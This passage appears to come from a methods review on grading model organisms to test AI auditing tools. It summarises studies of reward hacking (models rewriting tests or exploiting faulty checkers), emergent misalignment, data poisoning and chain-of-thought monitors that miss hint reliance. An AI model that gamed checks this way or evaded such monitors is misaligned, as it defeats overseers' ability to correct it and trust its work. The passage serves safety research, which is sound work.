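Their control models saw the same text shuffled at random over the pictures. Shuffling ensures that the cue carries no information about the answer, but it can also teach the model to ignore the cue. Before training, a higher suggested rating raised the model's own rating by 0.82; after training with shuffled suggestions, it raised it by only 0.007. A model that never sees the cue in training may instead keep following it. Jia and Wu found that Qwen3, fine-tuned only on general instructions, followed a misplaced note on 59.7 per cent of questions, far more often than their controls, which were trained on common-sense questions without notes. For a reliability ladder, the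 shuffled cue is the better zero-information control because it keeps the wording of the prompts and removes only the connection with the answer.

### Reliability under reinforcement learning

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, adjusted the same variable with an agent that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where code helps. They rewarded correct final answers and did not penalize unnecessary searches. At the strongest setting, every factual question but no mathematics problem came with an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags.

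To measure the shortcut, they added the instruction to new mathematics problems and checked how often the agent searched. The percentages below show how often it searched with and without the instruction. "Correlation" is the share of training questions with the instruction that were paired with search.

| Correlation | Rise in searches, DeepMath | Rise in searches, GSM8K | Searches, DeepMath | Searches, GSM8K | Accuracy, DeepMath | Accuracy, GSM8K |
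|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 | 23.4 / 1.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 | 48.8 / 57.4 | 81.6 / 93.4 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 | 13.4 / 1.3 | 9.7 / 0.7 | 55.6 / 57.2 | 86.2 / 91.2 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 | 13.5 / 1.8 | 8.7 / 0.3 | 54.4 / 58.0 | 87.2 / 89.6 |
| 70% | +0.0 | +0.0 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 59.8 / 61.4 | 91.2 / 94.2 |
| 60% | +1.4 | +0.0 | 1.5 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 55.8 / 61.2 | 91.4 / 94.6 |
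| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 | 3.3 / 1.2 | 0.7 / 0.0 | 52.6 / 57.8 | 91.4 / 91.0 |

The shortcut is clear at correlations of 80 per cent and above and mostly absent at 70 and below. The small rises at 50 and 60 per cent are probably noise, since agents trained without any cue showed differences of −0.3 to +1.8 points in the main tests. The cue carries no information at 50 per cent here, because there are only two kinds of question and they are equally common. With $k = 2$ the formula reduces to $1 - H(p)$. If half the training questions carried the instruction at every level, the shortcut appeared between 0.12 and 0.28 bits.

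Each row is a single run of 30 training steps, so the jump might occur somewhere else with another seed. The six doses on GSM8K produced roughly two levels of behaviour, and the ten doses used with the dogs in Yang and Kim's pictures had a similar result. In both cases, a tool could do well just by telling the two groups apart.

The shortcut also formed only for the tool that the agent had learned to use. Accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent during training, while accuracy on the mathematics problems stayed between 45 and 50. When Yang and colleagues attached code-related cues to the mathematics problems instead, they found no comparable rise in Python calls on factual questions. When they swapped the cues, search-related cues on the mathematics problems had no meaningful effect, and code-related cues on the factual questions added at most 3.5 points of unnecessary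 searching.

Yang and colleagues conclude that competence enables the shortcut and that a cue strengthens the shortcut when its meaning fits the tool. I put more weight on the second conclusion.

The model learned to use only one of the two tools, and search and code differ in many other ways. Still, if a model doesn't learn the task that carries the cue, there may be nothing for the auditing tools to detect at any incentive level.

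The choice of word mattered less in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. Jia and Wu's fine-tuned models followed a note with the nonsense word "Florp" on at least 99 per cent of questions, about as often as one with "Reward". A likely reason is that fine-tuning supplies the target answer every time, while reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already happens to do.

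### The share of bad examples

Mixing bad examples into good data is probably the easiest way to build a graded series, and Wilhelm and colleagues made their cheating series this way. The main difficulty is that the effect can depend heavily on how someone tests for it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, at shares from 0 to 100 per cent. Models trained only on insecure code often give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. On the standard test questions, the rate of such answers stayed below 0.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90 per cent insecure code. A system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string gave a very different picture:

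| Insecure code in training | GPT-4o, harmful answers | GPT-4.1, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

With this prompt, the overall rate rose steadily with the share, but on some individual questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three key shares and found that the confidence intervals for peak and trough didn't overlap, so the pattern wasn't just noise. A falling reading from an auditing tool tested on one such question could therefore be correct.

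Raising the share of insecure code in these mixtures also means more code of any kind and less chat. Dubiński and colleagues reduced this problem in another experiment by training only on recipes, where only the fish dishes contained poison. Even there, a higher share of poisonous recipes meant more fish. Replacing good answers with bad ones to the same questions would reduce the problem further, though competence may still suffer. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a dramatic drop in both technical performance and safety when 10 per cent of the training data was incorrect. The kind of error also matters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

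The doses worth testing may be very low. Jia and Wu trained models on common-sense questions, some of which had a note, always on the correct option. When a nominal 1 per cent of examples had the note (61 in 6,000), a note on a wrong option cut accuracy to 47.8 per cent for Gemma and 49.6 for Qwen3. At 10 per cent, accuracy fell to 8.0 and 10.4. Separate controls trained without notes scored 81.5 and 66.8. A scale of 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent would have missed most of this drop. Khalifa and Khan (2026) likewise found in *Countdown-Code* that fine-tuning on data with 1 per cent cheating examples was enough for cheating to resurface in later reinforcement learning.

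Jia and Wu can't tell whether the share or the absolute number of examples was responsible, because they didn't vary the size of the mixture. An experimenter should keep that size fixed and report both the share and the number.

### Paying more, or paying more often

In reinforcement learning, the obvious thing to vary is the size of the reward for misbehaving, but published sweeps of it are hard to find. Bottman and Oblomkov's ratio of rewards for honesty and bluffing comes closest. Yang and colleagues almost eliminated the shortcut with a penalty of 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call, but they tested no smaller penalties. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) multiplied the reward on selected parts of an answer by 1.5 or 3 to encourage a behaviour the developers wanted. This helped one common algorithm, GRPO, but destabilised another, PPO.

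GRPO can also make the size of a reward irrelevant. It generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out, the training signal for an answer is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose that cheating earns a bonus $b$, and that in a group of eight answers one cheats and the other seven earn nothing. The mean is $b/8$ and the standard deviation is $b\sqrt{7}/8$, so the cheating answer gets a signal of

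$$\frac{b - b/8}{b\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65.$$

Because the bonus cancels out, a bonus of 0.1 encourages cheating as strongly as a bonus of 10 on problems that the model can't solve honestly. The size matters only in groups where some answers earn a different reward, such as the reward for an honest solution. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, so the bonus would not cancel there.

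Varying how often the grader makes an error is more promising. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with a deliberately faulty checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". When the checker always made this mistake, the models stopped solving the sums and wrote useless code. Their accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent for Qwen and 2.0 per cent for OLMo, compared with 85.6 and 93.5 per cent after training with a correct checker. When it made the mistake 80 per cent of the time, learning was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50 per cent, the models no longer exploited the error.

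The difference in how often honest attempts and tricks are rewarded could explain these results. An honest attempt is rewarded when the model gets the sum right, which eventually happens more than 85 per cent of the time. Honest attempts can therefore earn more reward than a trick that works half the time, and slightly more than one that works 80 per cent of the time, but never more than one that always works. Consistent with this, the Qwen run at 80 per cent first headed towards collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps. Egashira and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

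The checker's errors have to depend on something the model does. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors and finds that they only slow learning as long as the checker accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts wrong answers more often, learning reverses. Changing the rate of random errors can therefore vary how well a model learns the task, but it gives the model no particular trick to learn.

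The same frequency of reward can also have opposite effects on two behaviours. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, rewarding each one every time it appeared. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same slightly negative association with correct answers. The first appeared in 12.8 per cent of the model's answers before training, and rewarding it ruined the model, which ended with an average true reward of 0.02. The second appeared in 5.9 per cent, and the model rewarded for it ended at 0.89. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, so the reward for it had no effect. Before grading a reward, an experimenter needs to know how often the model already shows the rewarded behaviour.

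Task performance is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the trick. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker on some training steps, this often rescued the models' accuracy, but in most cases the rewarded pattern still spread to nearly every answer because the models learned to include it in correct solutions.

### Training length and scaled adapters

Saving a model at several points during training produces a graded series with little extra work. But later copies have also had more time to change in every other way, and copies from one run aren't independent of each other. The number of training steps is also an unreliable guide to how much a model hacks. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that the point at which detectable reward hacking becomes dominant varies substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs, and that the initial rate of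 hacking doesn't determine it. The change can also be quick. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted near misses, their models were getting almost every wrong answer accepted by about step 50 of 500, so copies saved every 100 steps would have missed the rise.

Adapter scaling takes even less compute, since it needs only one trained model. Varying $q$ in the blend of original and fine-tuned weights, $W = (1-q)W_0 + qW_1$, changes how strongly the model expresses what it learned, but not the incentive it was trained under. A model trained with a note that is right 70 per cent of the time has also been trained on cases where the note is wrong, and may have learned when not to rely on it. Scaling an adapter trained with a perfect note to 70 per cent can't reproduce the effect of those cases. Behaviour also needn't change gradually with $q$. In one model organism, Wang and colleagues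 found that it barely changed until $q$ fell below 0.8.

There is a more serious problem for anyone testing a probe. If the change to the weights is small, the activations move roughly in a straight line as $q$ grows, from $h_0$ to $h_0 + q\Delta$. A linear probe with direction $w$ then reads

$$w \cdot h_0 + q\,(w \cdot \Delta),$$

which rises steadily whenever $w \cdot \Delta$ is positive. For a randomly chosen direction, that happens half the time. A meaningless probe would therefore have about a 1 in 2 chance of putting six scaled copies in the right order, compared with 1 in 720 if its readings were independent random numbers. A perfect order on such a ladder is very weak evidence that the probe works. Scaled copies are more useful for checking how a tool responds to small changes in a behaviour that it is already known to detect.

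### Placing the doses

For most purposes, cue reliability or reward frequency is the best thing to vary, because both change the incentive itself without changing the prompts. Evenly spaced levels of either are likely to waste most of the models.

Suppose that reliance follows an S-shaped logistic curve with its midpoint at $p = 0.89$, and goes from 10 to 90 per cent over an interval of 0.14, the narrowest rise that Jia and Wu fitted. Six evenly spaced doses would then give:

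| $p$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reliance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 58% | 97% |

Only one of these models is near the middle. Doses of 0.82, 0.86, 0.89, 0.92 and 0.96 would give expected reliance of about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and would be a much harder test for the tool.

Finding those doses requires a pilot. It can start with one run each of a shuffled-cue blank, the full dose and three or four values in between, then add runs where reliance jumps. The full ladder should have most of its rungs around that jump, several blanks, and at least one model at the full dose. Jia and Wu similarly ran extra seeds at 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. The pilot has to use the same model, task and training method as the full ladder, since the onset can shift with any of them.

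Under reinforcement learning, one pilot run per dose may not be enough. Bottman and Oblomkov's two runs at a ratio of 0.93 had opposite outcomes, and near such a threshold, running more seeds is more useful than testing more closely spaced doses. If every run ends up either fully honest or fully corrupted, no choice of doses will produce intermediate models, and the experimenter may have to change the task or the algorithm.

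The pilot should measure only reliance, because an experimenter who also looks at the tool's readings could end up choosing the doses at which the tool happens to work.

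## Measuring what each model learned

The dose is the only quantity on a ladder that the experimenter knows exactly, but it describes what went into training, while an auditing tool inspects the model that came out. An accurate tool's readings may therefore not follow the dose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. An experimenter who scored an accurate tool against the dose would count that difference as the tool's error.

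How much a network relies on a cue also depends on the cue's *availability*, roughly how easily the network can pick it up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) showed in experiments that availability can outweigh how well the cue predicts the label. The answer key therefore has to come from the trained models.

### Changing the cue and nothing else

To measure reliance, an experimenter gives a model the same questions twice and changes only the cue. Let $X = 1$ when the cue is present and $X = 0$ when it is absent, and let $Y = 1$ when the model gives the answer that the cue points to. The *total effect* is the rate of cue-matching answers with the cue minus the rate without it:

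$$\mathrm{TE} = P(Y=1 \mid X=1) - P(Y=1 \mid X=0).$$

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, for example, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) added a hint to mathematics problems, in the form of a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. One small model, which they had trained to answer without written reasoning, gave that answer to 25.5 per cent of the problems without the hint and 47.5 per cent with it. The total effect is $0.475 - 0.255 = 0.22$, or 22 percentage points. Using the hinted run alone would have more than doubled the estimate of the model's reliance on the hint, because the model could already solve a quarter of the problems.

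The 22 points are a net figure. If the hint had led the model to the right answer on 32 per cent of the problems and thrown it off on another 10 per cent, the total effect would have been the same. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how much the two rates reveal. Write $p_1$ for the rate with the cue and $p_0$ for the rate without it. At least a share

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

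of the cue-matching answers would not have occurred without the cue. In the example, $R$ is 46 per cent. The true share could be anything from there up to 100 per cent, and we can't tell which answers belong to it. As *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) also points out, a single cue-matching answer might have come out the same way without the cue.

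This is a problem for tools that judge individual answers. Suppose a tool flags a share $t$ of the cue-matching answers. Fu and Li's group proved that the share of cue-caused answers it catches, $r$, lies within

$$\max\left\{0, \frac{t + R - 1}{R}\right\} \le r \le \min\left\{1, \frac{t}{R}\right\}.$$

With $t = 0.40$ and $R = 0.463$, the tool might catch anywhere from none of them to 86 per cent, because every answer it flagged could be one the model would have given anyway. The choice of limit can reverse a conclusion. In one comparison by Fu and colleagues, further training raised a model's score by 12.45 points under the upper limit but lowered it by 6.22 under the lower one.

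The two limits are equal when $p_0$ is zero, which is a good reason to have the cue point to a wrong answer, since a model rarely gives one particular wrong answer without a cue. Some of the models that Ferreira and colleagues studied matched a randomly chosen wrong hint on less than 1 per cent of the mathematics problems and less than 10 per cent of a set of common-sense questions.

The researchers nevertheless used correct hints, because with wrong ones a tool could score well just by checking whether the answer matched the hint. Correct hints are better for testing a tool on individual answers, while wrong hints show more clearly how far the model follows them. An experimenter can use both, though a model may follow a correct hint and still reject a wrong one that it can check.

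Moving the cue also reveals reliance that adding it would miss. When Li and colleagues gave their picture-rating models helpful cues, the models' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with human ratings. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other.) Control models trained with shuffled cues had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, so the cue seemed to add only a little. Reversing the cues lowered the correlation to −0.027 when the cues were descriptions of the source and −0.011 when they were suggested ratings, while the control models' correlations hardly changed.

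Many behaviours don't involve a note or hint that could be moved. For their clinical model organisms, Wang and colleagues wrote pairs of medical questions that differed only in a patient characteristic, such as age, and trained models to give a biased answer when that characteristic was present. They required a high rate of biased answers with the characteristic and a low rate without it. The second requirement rules out a model that has learned to recommend aggressive treatment to everyone, which would show the behaviour at a high rate without relying on age.

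### Where the measurement goes wrong

Adding a cue also makes the prompt longer, and that alone can change answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), putting "Please answer this question:" before a question changed 1.3 to 4.0 per cent of answers across three reasoning models. For a Gemini model, this neutral phrase changed 1.4 per cent of answers, and the weakest real cue moved only 2.2 per cent in its direction. Without this comparison, the 2.2 per cent would have looked like a small but real reliance on the cue.

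The disturbance can be much larger. Two of the models that Ferreira and colleagues tested had total effects of about −25 and −27 points on mathematics, so they did worse after the user told them the right answer. The unfamiliar sentence probably disrupted their answers, since they are unlikely to have learned to avoid correct suggestions. Testing them with a neutral sentence of the same length would show whether it did.

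Dropping questions based on their results introduces another error. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sampled four answers to each question with a misleading hint and four without, and skipped every question on which the hint had no positive effect. This is reasonable for testing whether a tool notices hints that worked, but it would be a bad way to measure reliance. A model that ignores hints might still pick the hinted option a quarter of the time. By chance, its hinted runs would contain more answers matching the hint than its unhinted runs on about 34 per cent of questions, and averaging over only those questions would give this model a positive reliance score. The reference value should therefore be averaged over all the questions, including those with negative effects.

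The measurement also needs many questions. With 300 questions and rates of 60 and 10 per cent, the standard error of the total effect is about 3 percentage points if we treat the two runs as independent. An experimenter can't correctly rank two models whose reliance differs by less than that.

### A ladder spaced by reliance

Ferreira and colleagues were comparing tools across models that reason in different ways. Some models wrote out their reasoning, others answered at once, and two kinds, CODI and SIM-CoT, replaced the written steps with a few internal vectors that nobody can read directly. But the models differed so much in how heavily they relied on the hint, with some not relying on it at all, that the researchers couldn't tell whether a tool did better because of how a model reasoned or how much it relied on the hint.

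They therefore fine-tuned every model further on data that included hinted questions, using three random seeds. During each run, they measured the total effect every five updates and saved a copy of the model whenever the effect had risen more than 3 points above the last saved value. Each run produced roughly six to ten copies.

| Model | Original effect, mathematics | Original effect, common sense | Mathematics after fine-tuning, without / with hint | Final effect | Share of possible effect |
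|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | +22.0 | +6.7 | 25.3 / 99.6 | 74.3 | 99% |
| Written reasoning | −3.2 | +23.5 | 59.5 / 98.6 | 39.1 | 97% |
| CODI | −24.8 | +1.0 | 54.4 / 94.5 | 40.1 | 88% |
| SIM-CoT | −26.6 | +2.0 | 54.5 / 93.4 | 38.9 | 85% |

By the end, the model without reasoning had almost twice the total effect of the others. Most of that difference comes from its weaker mathematics. A correct hint can only help on problems that the model would otherwise get wrong, so the total effect can't exceed $1 - p_0$. Dividing by this maximum gives the last column, where the four models are much closer together. On any ladder in which higher doses damage ability, the total effect of correct cues could also rise partly because the models had become worse at the task.

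Spacing a ladder by reliance avoids the problem of evenly spaced doses producing only two levels of behaviour. But saving a copy when a noisy estimate jumps tends to select copies whose estimates are too high. This may be why the average gap between neighbouring copies of the written-reasoning model was only 1.5 points on the common-sense questions, half the intended minimum. Measuring each saved copy again on fresh questions would correct this bias.

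The copies let Ferreira and colleagues score each tool at many levels of reliance. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token, so every question had one answer with the hint and one without. They counted a question as a case of reliance if the hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. A probe on the activations at the answer was the best tool for most tasks and kinds of model.

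Tools that read the written reasoning did well on mathematics, where the final answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79 per cent of reliant cases and only 4 per cent of the rest. On common-sense questions, the reasoning never mentioned the final answer in 26 per cent of reliant cases and 7 per cent of the rest. Swapping in another question's reasoning for the reliant cases raised the AUROC of a text-reading tool from 0.68 to 0.82. The tool was evidently detecting mismatches between reasoning and answer, which accompany reliance more on some tasks than on others.

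These scores show how well a tool separates cases within each copy. They don't show whether its average reading rises from one copy to the next, which a calibration curve needs, but the same copies could be used to measure that too.

### A ladder scored against dose

In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) wanted models that protect living systems even under pressure to meet a business target. They asked whether an outsider could tell how strongly a model had been trained to do this, and used the known strength of the training incentive to check the answer. They made three versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with low-rank adapters, training on a small collection of documents about human, ecological and AI welfare, including 198 adapted World Bank project evaluations.

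The *light* recipe was plain training on this text. The *middle* recipe gave extra weight to words that mattered for decisions and added stories about repairing harm. The *heavy* recipe kept both additions and raised the adapter's rank, which sets its capacity, from 16 to 64.

They then tested the models on 22 scenarios that each included an option that did irreversible harm, and ran each scenario at six levels of pressure. The lowest level was neutral, and higher ones made a single metric the only goal or threatened to decommission the model. The *breaking rate* is the share of scenarios in which the model chose the harmful option. The *breaking score* is the area under the curve of breaking rate against pressure, scaled so that a model that always chooses the harmful option scores 1. The counts below follow from the published rates.

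| Model, in dose order | Harmful choices (of 132) | Breaking score | Breaking score with free-text answers | Gap | Log-margin relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36 | 0.250 | 0.409 | +0.159 | 0 |
| Light | 1 | 0.004 | 0.095 | +0.091 | +2.09 |
| Middle | 5 | 0.027 | 0.205 | +0.178 | −0.11 |
| Heavy | 13 | 0.086 | 0.232 | +0.146 | +0.83 |

All three recipes worked, and none lowered scores on a 50-question general-knowledge test. The heavier the recipe, the more often the model broke. The models ranked in the same order when they answered in free text and when a system prompt told them to speak in favor of the environment and follow the business numbers. Under that prompt, the scores were 0.068, 0.309 and 0.595 in dose order, and 0.973 for the base model.

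Northen and Wang also set two admission requirements for tools that might recover the dose. A tool's scores must have a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with the dose, and must separate the heavy model from the light one, scenario by scenario, with an AUROC of at least 0.80. With only three or four models, a tool must order them perfectly to reach a correlation of 0.90.

They tested two candidates, and both failed. One was the gap between the free-text and immediate breaking scores. The idea was that a model with a shallow disposition would hold firm when it had to answer at once but talk itself into the harmful option when it had room to reason. The gap had a correlation of 0.50 with the dose. By that reasoning it should have shrunk as the dose rose, so even the partial agreement was in the wrong direction. (Their text describes the light model's gap as the largest, but their figures make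 it the smallest.)

The other candidate was a log-margin, the log-probability of a fixed protective answer minus that of a matching harmful one. It had a correlation of 0.00 and put the middle model slightly below the base, although the middle model broke far less often.

The gap's correlation of 0.50 and the log-margin's of 0.00 aren't comparable, because the first covers only the three trained models and the second also includes the base. The log-margin's correlation is −0.50 on the trained models alone, and both correlations are 0.00 on all four models. Neither candidate comes near the threshold either way.

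### Does the dose really run backwards?

Northen and Wang conclude that nobody can determine the dose from outside on this ladder, and that heavier training made the disposition less robust. Their own breaking score complicates the first claim. Among the trained models, it rises with each increase in dose, from 0.004 to 0.086, so an auditor who had seen this ladder would know that a higher score means a heavier recipe. But the base model scores 0.250, so the score falls to almost nothing before it climbs. If it changes gradually between the tested doses, a score of 0.05 could come from a dose lighter than the light recipe or from one between the middle and heavy recipes. To convert that score into a dose, an auditor would need to know which side of the low point the model is on.

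The second claim is weaker because "heavier" covers several changes at once, and we can't tell which of them mattered. For example, stories about repairing harm might teach a model that harm is repairable, which would make it more likely to choose the harmful option. A run that added only the stories would test this guess. Only the step from middle to heavy changes the adapter alone, and the evidence there is 5 harmful choices against 13.

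Each recipe also had only one training run. Repeating the tests with free-text answers or a different system prompt doesn't help with this, because every test used the same three trained models. If the heavy run happened to turn out badly, it would look bad in every test. Changing only the seed moved the small Llama model's harmfulness score by 0.09. That score uses a different scale and the model is much smaller, but a comparable effect here would be as large as the whole difference between light and heavy (0.082).

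Even the measurement of a single model isn't very stable. When Northen and Wang reran the base model with only the software library's version changed, its breaking score moved from 0.250 to 0.196, which means at least six of its 132 decisions changed. They answer, fairly, that they scored all the trained models with the same software, but a different version might not shift every model equally. Running the middle model at higher numerical precision cut its harmful choices at the highest pressure from four to one, though the order of the three models stayed the same. Training each recipe with several seeds and varying one lever at a time would settle whether the reversal is real.

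If it is, a tool that measured the strength of the disposition perfectly would rank the light model highest and the heavy one lowest. Its correlation with the dose would be −1 on the trained models and 0.2 with the base model included, so an accurate tool would fail the gate. A tool that measured how much training had changed the weights might pass without detecting anything about the disposition.

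Northen and Wang distinguish the dose from how well the disposition holds, and argue that the latter matters for deployment. Their gate suits a tool meant to estimate training effort, but it can't validate one meant to measure what the model will do.

### When later training changes the scale

A ladder's doses can also lose their meaning when training continues. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan gave models two files they could edit, one with an arithmetic puzzle and one with the test that checks the solution. Reward hacking here means passing the test with a wrong solution, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A program can check the arithmetic exactly, so the hacking rate doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

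The fine-tuning data consisted of about 15,600 worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, including everything that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted. Models fine-tuned on this data started reinforcement learning with hacking rates near zero. Qwen2.5-7B then learned to exploit the test within 100 steps, and it hacked 96.3 per cent of the time in the final evaluation. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout.

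When Khalifa and Khan removed the cheats from the data before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning. So the models fine-tuned with and without cheats behaved almost identically at the start of reinforcement learning and very differently at the end. A tool that told them apart at the start would have found an important difference, but checking its result against their hacking rates at that point would have made it look like a false alarm.

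They also built a short ladder for each of three smaller models, using 2,000 training examples of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent were cheating examples. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 80 per cent at all three doses, and the dose affected only how soon it reached that rate. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 per cent at the 5 per cent dose and reached roughly 45 to 52 per cent at the higher doses. A good auditing tool should therefore give nearly equal readings for the three finished Llama models, and a clearly lower reading for the 5 per cent Qwen model than for the other two Qwen models.

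They attribute these differences to the percentage of cheats, because the size of the dataset was fixed. But the number of cheats therefore rose with the percentage, from 100 to 400, so the design can't separate the two. The differences may come from the number instead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 malicious documents compromised models to a similar degree, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

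Later training can also erase the effect of a dose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, GPT-4o became misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and further training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Later training can instead increase reliance on a cue. In the image experiments of *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), making a cue less reliable early in training reduced or delayed dependence on it, but fine-tuning on shortcut-rich data could quickly undo the benefit. An experimenter should therefore measure reliance after all training has finished, using the same weights that the tool inspects.

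The measurement also has to cover the situations the tool's users care about. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the Qwen2.5-7B model that hacked 96 per cent of the arithmetic puzzles cheated in 38 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests. On harder problems from LeetCode, the figure was 14 per cent. There the model also used a different trick, typically writing the expected outputs into its code. None of these figures alone measures the model's reliance, and a tool could track one and miss the others.

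### Which reference for which tool

The choice between dose and reliance depends on what people will conclude from the tool's reading.

| What the tool claims to show | Typical tools | Score it against |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Behavioural tests, automated investigators, probes for hacking or deception | Reliance, measured on other questions |
| Whether a cue changed a particular answer | Tools that read written reasoning, probes at the answer | Reliance, answer by answer |
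| What went into training | Tools that trace behaviour to training examples, estimates of training effort | Dose |
| What later training may bring out | Early-warning features | Reliance after a fixed course of further training |

Using different questions for the tool and the reference matters most for behavioural tests. If both use the same prompts, they will agree even when both miss the behaviour on other prompts.

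Early-warning tools are the hardest to score because it is unclear what to score them against. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes an internal feature linked to toxic characters that became clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the standard test still found no misaligned answers. That reading is a false alarm if scored against the test, but correct if scored against the dose, meaning the share of bad data. If the feature is meant to warn of future behaviour, the dose is still the wrong reference, because the feature might only be responding to traces of the bad examples. The standard test can also miss misalignment, since Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only when the prompt resembled the training data. An experimenter could try such prompts first, then put every model through the same further training and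 check whether higher readings had predicted worse behaviour.

Truth probes don't fit either axis, because their ranking of cases should stay accurate even as the model becomes less honest.

Even when reliance is the reference, the dose is still useful, because the experimenter assigned it and nothing about the finished model could have influenced it. Reliance and the tool's reading, however, may both be higher in one model simply because its training run went further in every respect. The most informative models for testing whether a tool detects what was learned, or only the make-up of the training data, are those with the same dose and different reliance. Bottman and Oblomkov's two runs are an example, since honesty survived in one and collapsed in the other. A tool that detects only the make-up of the data should give both models the same reading. If its readings differ in the right direction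 over several such pairs, it must be responding to something the models learned.

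## Keeping other differences out of the ladder

Models with the same dose share their training data, but the data change from one rung of a ladder to the next. More planted examples usually mean a narrower range of topics, a more distinctive style, a larger shift from the base model and more damage to general ability. A tool may respond to any of these side effects rather than the planted behaviour.

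### The trace that narrow training leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how strong such a side effect can be. They studied 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on narrow material such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions $j$:

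$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big).$$

The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Yet when these differences were converted into words, 20 to 80 per cent of the top 20 words at the most informative position were related to the training material.

They then gave the results to an investigator, a language model that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. With five questions to the models, it identified at least the broad objective for 91 per cent of the organisms. An investigator without the activation differences did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

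The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. Every training document shares a theme, so a model can lower its training error by always representing that theme. To test this, Minder and colleagues reset the activations along $\bar{\delta}$ to their original values. Three models then predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better. The broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so a tool that depends on the trace may do well on model organisms and fail on ordinary models.

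Mixing 4,000 to 80,000 ordinary, unrelated documents into a set of 40,000 planted ones shrank the trace considerably. Even the smallest addition made a large difference, and with equal amounts of both, the investigator's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the broad topic. But a small Llama model also absorbed the false facts less well when its data were mixed. Training on fewer planted documents also weakened both the trace and the belief in the false facts.

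This is a problem for any ladder that grades the share of bad examples, because each lower rung mixes in more unrelated data. If the trace behaves the same way there, it should change most near the top of the scale, where the first unrelated examples come in. In Wilhelm and colleagues' cheating series, that is the step from 90 to 100 per cent. Their probe was fitted to the two ends of the series, so it could have learned the trace instead of the cheating. The Qwen scores level off, which is some evidence against this for Qwen.

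### The same behaviour, with very different readings

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 organisms to find out how much a tool's reading can vary when the behaviour stays the same. They used two base models of about a billion parameters each, OLMo and Gemma, and three harmless quirks: stating false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts.

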